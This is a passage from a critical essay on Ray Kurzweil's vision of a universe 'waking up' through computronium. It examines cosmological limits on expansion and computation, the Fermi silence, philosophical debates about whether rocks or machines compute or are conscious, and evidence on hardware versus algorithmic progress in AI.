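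Holding a wormhole open requires negative energy, and nobody knows how to produce nearly enough of it. The mouths also have to travel through ordinary space slower than light, so they could not reach a galaxy that light can no longer reach. Kurzweil mentions a suggestion that natural wormholes from the early universe might already connect distant places, which would avoid this restriction. Astronomers have never observed one.

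His other idea is to change the speed of light. He cites a finding that it may have changed by 4.5 parts in 10^8 over the past two billion years. He also cites the astronomer John Webb's 2001 report that the fine-structure constant, which depends partly on the speed of light, looked slightly different in the light of 68 quasars. Neither result has held up well. The first came from the remains of a natural nuclear reactor at Oklo in Gabon, and later analyses of the site were consistent with no change. Physicists found that distortions in the instruments' wavelength scales could explain much of the quasar signal, and in 2022 measurements of light from one bright quasar with a more precise spectrograph, ESPRESSO, showed no change to within about two parts in a million.

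Kurzweil argues that engineering can greatly amplify subtle effects. Engineers would have to amplify the Oklo effect about twenty million times to double the speed of light, and even that would do almost nothing for his earlier timetable.

### What cosmic expansion leaves within reach

Kurzweil concedes that without a shortcut, civilization would be confined to its light cone, the region that a signal sent now could eventually reach. He doesn't give its size. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates it in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), using the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space is accelerating. Light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies, because the space in between expands too quickly.

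Ord calls the region still within reach the "affectable universe". Its radius, measured by where galaxies are now, is 16.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. The ratio of the volumes is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 percent. More than 95 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe are therefore permanently out of reach, even for the most advanced nanobots.

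There is little reason to hurry, because only about three of the many billions of reachable galaxies pass out of reach each year. A century's delay would lose about three hundred. In about 150 billion years, though, the expansion of the universe will cut off the Local Group (the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies) from everything else. Probes and colonies could send messages home only from within half the reachable radius, which contains an eighth of the reachable volume.

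Losing 95 percent reduces the total amount of computing by only a little more than one power of ten. The affectable universe contains something like 10^21 stars. If each had a planetary system with Kurzweil's 10^69 cps of cold computers, the total would be 10^90 cps. Kurzweil's number for the universe misstates Lloyd's limit but happens to be about right for this total.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman ask how much computing a civilization could do given unlimited time. They imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads at nearly the speed of light, converts the matter it meets into radiation, and beams the energy home. Only machines in the nearest eighth of the volume within the cosmic horizon can send any energy back, and the expansion of the universe stretches the returning radiation until, on average, an eighth of its energy is left.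 The civilization can therefore collect 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. A correction for the matter in today's universe would roughly double this figure.

An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, because its horizon emits faint radiation. That temperature is about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, given by ħH/2πk, where H is the expansion rate. Krauss and Starkman assume that processing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, the minimum Landauer found for erasing one. Dividing the uncorrected energy by this amount gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Machines left to compute where they are would process only about a sixth of the total, because each has a limited time before it loses contact with home.

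From this they conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. Reaching 10^120 bits from a single bit would take about 400 doublings, or 600 years at eighteen months each. That estimate is generous, because the world is already far past one bit. The limit leaves ample room for Kurzweil's solar-system computers, but it rules out endless growth.

Reversible computing might offer a way out, since it avoids the energy loss from erasing bits. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmology and the meaning of life, Krauss and Starkman accepted this possibility in theory but objected that erasure itself can't be made reversible. A computer with finite memory could keep running the same reversible program, but it would have to erase something to take in new information or correct errors. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life might last indefinitely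 on analog rather than digital computers. Kurzweil suggests moving into newly engineered universes, though he notes that no multiverse theory allows communication between universes beyond passing on basic laws and constants.

All these limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord notes some evidence against the standard cosmological model, and if the acceleration stopped, much more of the universe could come within reach.

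### The silent sky

If intelligence spreads this way, other civilizations should have spread already. Kurzweil begins with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations broadcasting in the galaxy by multiplying the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life arises. He gets 1,250,000 civilizations with optimistic fractions and about one with more cautious fractions, and he takes this range mainly as a measure of how little we know.

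He then adds his 2001 essay's forecast that a species begins to expand within a couple of centuries of inventing computing. Almost any civilization older than ours would be older by millions of years, so with billions of them in the observable universe, the sky should be "ablaze with intelligent transmissions". Because it is silent, he thinks humanity is in the lead. Some civilizations may have destroyed themselves, gone into hiding or changed their means of communication, but he finds it implausible that all of them did.

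Kurzweil uses the anthropic principle to answer the objection that humans are very unlikely to be the first civilization. He argues that if humans had not evolved, they would not be here to ask the question. This explains why people find themselves on a planet with life, but not why they are ahead of everyone else. He could make a better argument from his own premises. If the first civilization in a region turns all the matter there into computers, no later species can evolve there, so any species that sees an untouched sky must be early.

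The astronomer Milan Ćirković has a different reason to expect silence. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, summarizes his 2006 paper "Too early?", in which he argues that the universe becomes more hospitable to life as it ages, so it is too soon for the absence of extraterrestrials to be a paradox. This helps Kurzweil's conclusion by making humanity's early arrival less surprising. But if few civilizations have had time to appear, the silence is also weak evidence about what they do once they exist.

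The silence is also weaker evidence about distant galaxies than Kurzweil implies. A civilization a billion light-years away that expands at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only ten million years after the first light from its expansion. Until that light arrived, we would see no sign of the expansion. The solar system's untouched state shows only that no civilization began expanding near enough and early enough to have reached it.

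A more damaging reply is that the silence is evidence against Kurzweil's premise as well as against extraterrestrials. It rules out the combination of many older civilizations and rapid, visible expansion, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose someone initially gives each a probability of one half, independently. The silence eliminates one of four equally likely cases. Civilizations expand as Kurzweil predicts in only one of the remaining three, so the probability of his premise falls from a half to a third.

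Kurzweil's point that billions of civilizations would not all make the same choice defends the premise only against explanations that depend on choice. A physical obstacle, such as nanobots being unable to survive the trip or stop at the end of it, would hold back every civilization, including humanity, whatever they chose.

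## Whether a universe full of computers would be a mind

A universe full of computronium is still several steps from being awake, and Kurzweil's wording tends not to distinguish those steps. All matter changes state constantly, but few of those changes do useful computing. Not all useful computing is intelligent, and an intelligent machine might still feel nothing.

### What the rock computes

Kurzweil uses his rock, at 10^42 calculations per second, as a baseline for judging the brain. He defines computational efficiency as the fraction of an object's computation that is useful. Dropping a stone from a known height shows how long the fall takes. Kurzweil values this at about one calculation per second, which gives the stone an efficiency of 10^-42. The brain performs 10^16 calculations per second out of a possible 10^42, so its efficiency is 10^-26. This is sixteen orders of magnitude above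 the stone and twenty-six below a perfectly organized kilogram of matter.

He does the same for memory. The stone's atoms hold 10^27 bits by his count, but its surface could store perhaps a thousand usable bits, an efficiency of 10^-24. The brain's working knowledge comes to about 10^13 bits, or 10^-14 of what its atoms could hold.

The brain's scores depend on what Kurzweil calls the equivalence principle, under which only the computation in the simpler of two methods counts if both give the same result. So whenever a programmer finds a shorter way to do what brains do, every brain's calculated efficiency falls, even though brains haven't changed. Kurzweil's 2024 estimate of 10^14 operations per second, for example, lowers the figure from 10^-26 to 10^-28.

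A larger problem is that the 10^42 he divides by is a count of computation only if nearly any physical change is a calculation. Lloyd holds a view of this kind, that every physical system registers information just by existing and processes it by evolving. Farrell Media's *There They Go Again* (2008) quotes the physicist Sean Carroll's account of a panel where the physicist Tony Leggett asked Lloyd what kind of process would not count as a computer. Lloyd answered, "Yeah, good question." If every process counts, saying that the rock computes adds nothing to saying that its atoms move.

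Counting every physical change in a rock as computation gives a valid upper limit, since organized computing can't involve more changes than there are. The count becomes a problem when Kurzweil moves from what a rock does to what engineers could build. The molecules in a litre of air collide about 10^32 times a second. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that colliding balls can carry out any logical operation if each ball starts in exactly the right place. But every collision magnifies the smallest error in a ball's path, so the calculation soon fails. The collision rate therefore doesn't show that a litre of air could be programmed to perform 10^32 calculations per second. A rock is more orderly than air, but its rate of activity is no better as evidence of what an engineer could control.

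### Whether a rock could already be thinking

The philosopher Hilary Putnam took the objection much further in 1988, arguing that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program with a list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through the proof, using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and a program that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we label every state it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and every state in the other minutes B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. Other labels would give any other sequence. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, the rock already has one without being turned into computronium.

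Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who responded to Lloyd's talk on Edge, tells a more colourful version. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, he records the paths of a meteor shower as a string of numbers, then searches for a computer that would read those numbers as a program equivalent to a brain. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, he does the same with the raindrops in a storm and asks whether the storm is conscious, and whether its consciousness is yours. The story is less damaging than it looks, because whoever found the right computer would have built a brain's worth of structure into it, and the rain would contribute only a list of numbers.

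Chalmers makes the related point against Putnam that the labels record only what the rock happened to do during those seven minutes. A real implementation must also be such that if the system had been in state C, it would have gone on to D. A videotape of somebody's life passes through the right sequence, but it couldn't have responded to anything differently.

Chalmers has to revise this answer, because a rock that contains a clock and something like a dial, a part that stays wherever it is set, does satisfy all the conditionals for any automaton without inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. He replaces them with combinatorial automata, whose states have many components, each in its own region of the physical system and each changing in a way that depends on the others. Faking an automaton with just three components by trick labelling would require every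 part of the system to record the previous state of every other part, so the record would triple at each step and reach about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after a hundred steps. A rock can't hold a record that large, so any physical system that implements a complicated automaton of this kind must really have the matching causal structure.

Some philosophers doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances can matter so much. Chalmers cites Tim Maudlin, who asked how blocking an unused connection could change what somebody is experiencing. Bishop raises the same worry about Chalmers's view in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Suppose an engineer removes, one by one, all the branches of a conscious robot's program that it won't use today. Its behaviour today stays exactly the same. Either its experience fades because it lost parts it wasn't using, or a mere playback of a fixed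 series of steps is conscious too. Shagrir raises a different problem in *computation implementation cognition*, that one physical system may implement several automata at once, which would seem to give it several minds. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can be associated with more than one mind.

The objections by Maudlin and Bishop concern experience. For intelligence, Chalmers's answer seems good enough, because an intelligent system has to cope with situations that might have arisen as well as those that did. His answer also helps Kurzweil by explaining why computronium could think when a rock cannot. But it undermines Kurzweil's efficiency scale, because the rock lacks the required structure altogether, rather than being a thinker with an efficiency of 10^-42. We can also infer little from 10^42 about how much of that structure would fit into a kilogram.

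### Hardware and software

A well-organized computer can still run worthless programs. Lanier raised this point in 2000, in an essay attacking what he saw as the dogma of the computer revolution. In *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, Lanier (2001) asks whether technologists' optimism about ever faster hardware hides a lack of comparable improvement in software. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people immersed in today's difficulties to miss where their work is leading.

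Kurzweil's more substantial answer was that the brain's design must be fairly small. In his 2002 talk, he put the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or about 23 million once repeated sequences are compressed, which was less than Microsoft Word took up. By his estimate, a mature brain contains thousands of trillions of bytes, so nearly all of that information must come from somewhere other than the genome. He argued that the genome sets rough rules for wiring, chance fills in the details, and the brain then organizes itself by learning. This is a good argument that nobody needs to write a mind line by line, but a short design could still be hard to find.

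*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, is the best-known version of the software objection. They argued that faster hardware wouldn't produce human-level intelligence without a deep scientific understanding of how cognition works, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. They attributed this to a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further.

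Kurzweil answered that software had improved at least as much as hardware. In his example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But production planning is a precisely defined mathematical problem, and Allen and Greaves were asking about abilities that nobody had managed to define.

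Later progress in AI fits neither side's view especially well. Language models now do expert work in mathematics and programming. Their developers trained large, fairly general networks on enormous amounts of text, without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary and without copying the brain region by region, which was Kurzweil's main plan. Kurzweil acknowledges part of this in his 2024 book, where he credits new algorithms and large data sets, as well as cheaper computing, for breakthroughs that came sooner than experts had expected.

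It is hard to say how much of the progress came from computing power, because the best methods need a lot of it to work well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which looks like a large independent contribution from software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that gain, which adds up to a factor of about 22,000 by 2023. Removing individual innovations from small models explained less than a factor of ten. Most of the explained gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so much of the apparent progress in software disappears at small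 scale.

This helps Kurzweil more than Allen and Greaves. Cheap computing let researchers discover which methods work at scale, as well as run programs that people had already thought of. But the evidence comes from computers very far below his limits. A cold computer at 10^42 cps could carry out 10^27 operations, more than the largest training runs of 2025, in a millionth of a billionth of a second. Data, experiments and worthwhile problems would then be scarcer than computation. Nobody knows how much more intelligent a system becomes when it has 10^69 cps instead of 10^42. Kurzweil's habit of converting cps into numbers of human minds doesn't answer the question, because a billion copies of one mediocre mathematician may never prove what a single better one can.

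### Whether the computers would be conscious

John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the *New York Review of Books* in 1999, and the two argued in its letters pages. Searle relied on his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to produce convincing Chinese answers to Chinese questions. The man doesn't understand the conversation, and Searle says that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has only the rules. He thinks more computing power would not change this, since simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm in detail doesn't get anyone wet.

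Kurzweil replied that the man is only one part, like a computer's central processor, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. He also thinks the story is misleading because a rule book good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker would have to be about as complicated as a brain. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from his account of implementation. He argues that the marks on paper have their own causal organization, distinct from that of the man's brain, so if organization produces minds, there should be two minds in the room.

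It is unresolved whether running the right program would be enough to make a universe full of computers conscious. Searle never denied that a machine could be conscious, since he regarded the brain as one. He held that consciousness depends on the causal powers of brain tissue, and that a program alone doesn't duplicate them. Kurzweil's reply to Searle's Chinese room shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese proves nothing about the whole system, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system feels anything. Chalmers considers it plausible but not obvious that minds arise from causal organization. In *AI and Consciousness*, a sceptical overview, Schwitzgebel (2026) expects that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, with no way to tell which theories are right.

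Kurzweil is more cautious about this than his slogan suggests. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said at that year's Singularity Summit that a machine wouldn't need quantum computing to pass the Turing test, then asked separately whether consciousness might need quantum effects. In the *Dialog from Chapter 7 of "The Singularity is Near"*, one of the imaginary conversations in the 2005 book, he says it is debatable which entities are conscious. He finds it even more mysterious why his own consciousness belongs to this particular person, who read Tom Swift Jr. books as a child.

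By 2024 Kurzweil had a theory of consciousness: in the third chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, "Who Am I?", he favours panprotopsychism, which Chalmers has discussed at length. It holds that the basic ingredients of matter have properties that aren't experiences but produce experience in the right combination. Kurzweil adds that the right combination is complex information processing like that in brains, whether in carbon or silicon. This would make "waking up" almost literal, because matter would already have the properties needed for experience, and engineers would arrange it so that they produce experience.

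Kurzweil's conclusion depends mostly on the addition, which panprotopsychism doesn't supply. Someone could accept panprotopsychism and still think that only living cells combine the ingredients properly. The view even gives a mild reason to doubt his conclusion, because if experience depends on hidden properties of matter, two machines made of different materials might run the same program and differ in what they feel. Kurzweil accepts that no experiment can settle the matter and that treating a machine as conscious takes a leap of faith.

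### What "wake up" means

Kurzweil's texts most clearly support the weakest meaning of "waking up", that matter everywhere will take part in intelligent processes. The universe could wake up in this sense without itself being a mind, if enough of the things in it were intelligent. In the 2003 interview, the interviewer suggested that Kurzweil was describing a purely physical accomplishment, in which technology would put human intelligence into nonintelligent matter. Kurzweil answered "Exactly", and called it "a form of enlightenment".

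In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil asks whether the intelligent universe will be many beings, one being, or everybody merged, but doesn't answer. Physics favours many beings, because signals take about a hundred thousand years to cross the Milky Way. Signals cross the brain many times during a human thought, so a galaxy unified in the same way would need millions of years for each thought.

Even a kilogram of computronium might be hard to run as a single mind at full speed. Lloyd calculates that each bit in his ultimate laptop flips about ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so distant parts must work almost independently. In a cold computer of the same size, each bit would flip about three hundred thousand times. A neuron rarely fires more than once or twice while a signal crosses the brain. Designers could make the parts wait for one another, but the machine would lose much of its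 speed. Computronium looks better suited to running an enormous number of separate minds than to being one mind.

Kurzweil claims at least once that the universe will have felt experience. In a conversation with Bill Gates in chapter 7 of the 2005 book, he says that the universe, once saturated with intelligence, will "wake up", be conscious, and be sublimely intelligent. He lists consciousness separately from intelligence, so he can't mean only that matter will compute well. This is the strongest version of his claim and the one he argues for least. In 2005 he had no theory of consciousness to support it, and the theory he adopted later rests on a leap of faith.

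### Intelligence, cosmology and God

Near the end of chapter 6 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that intelligence is "more powerful than cosmology", which sums up what he had been saying about smart matter since 2001. In the 2003 interview, he complains that cosmologists treat the universe as a big dumb machine and never give intelligence any role in its fate. This wasn't quite fair, since Freeman Dyson had published calculations in 1979 on how life might survive in a universe that expands forever, and in the 1990s the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life would eventually take control of a collapsing universe and acquire unlimited computing power.

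The claim also overstates what intelligence can do. A clever civilization can find the most efficient way to move a star, but it still has to supply the energy. In the standard model, the energy of empty space makes up about 70 percent of the universe's total and drives its accelerating expansion. Ordinary matter, the material that could become computronium, makes up about 5 percent, and nobody knows of a way to use it to change how the energy of empty space behaves.

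In their conversation, Gates asks Kurzweil whether there is a God in this new religion. Kurzweil answers that there isn't yet, but there will be, and that the awakened universe is about as close to God as he can imagine. In chapter 7, he also argues that evolution moves toward greater knowledge, beauty, creativity and love. Monotheistic traditions ascribe these qualities to God without limit, so he concludes that evolution moves toward God but never gets there.

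Both critics and admirers have drawn religious parallels. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier had already called the wider outlook "cybernetic totalism", a dogma that might transform human experience more than any earlier religion or ideology, partly because it is so pleasing to the mind. In the praise printed at the front of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* writes that Kurzweil has "nailed" his tome to our front door, an image that recalls Martin Luther, and that his claims, if true, would mean the end of the world as we know it and the beginning of utopia.

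Reviewers of both books enjoyed the scale of Kurzweil's vision more than they tested it. The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing the 2005 book in *Nature*, found the speculation great fun but recommended "a huge dose of salt". The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, observes that a conscious machine like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was only a milestone for Kurzweil. His Singularity is closer to the film's psychedelic last act, which the film leaves unexplained.

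In chapter 7, Kurzweil responds to the charge that his views are religious. The writer George Gilder had described them as a substitute faith for people who have lost their traditional one. Kurzweil accepts the resemblance but says that he wasn't looking for a faith, and that being a Singularitarian is a matter of understanding rather than belief. He began studying technology trends so that he could time his inventions for when the world would be ready for them, and his larger conclusions followed from those trends.

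This is a fair defence of the forecasts, because anyone can check whether a prediction about computing per dollar is right, whatever hopes inspired it. It doesn't work for the claim that the universe will become conscious. No trend in the price of computing leads to that conclusion, and by Kurzweil's own account no experiment could confirm it.
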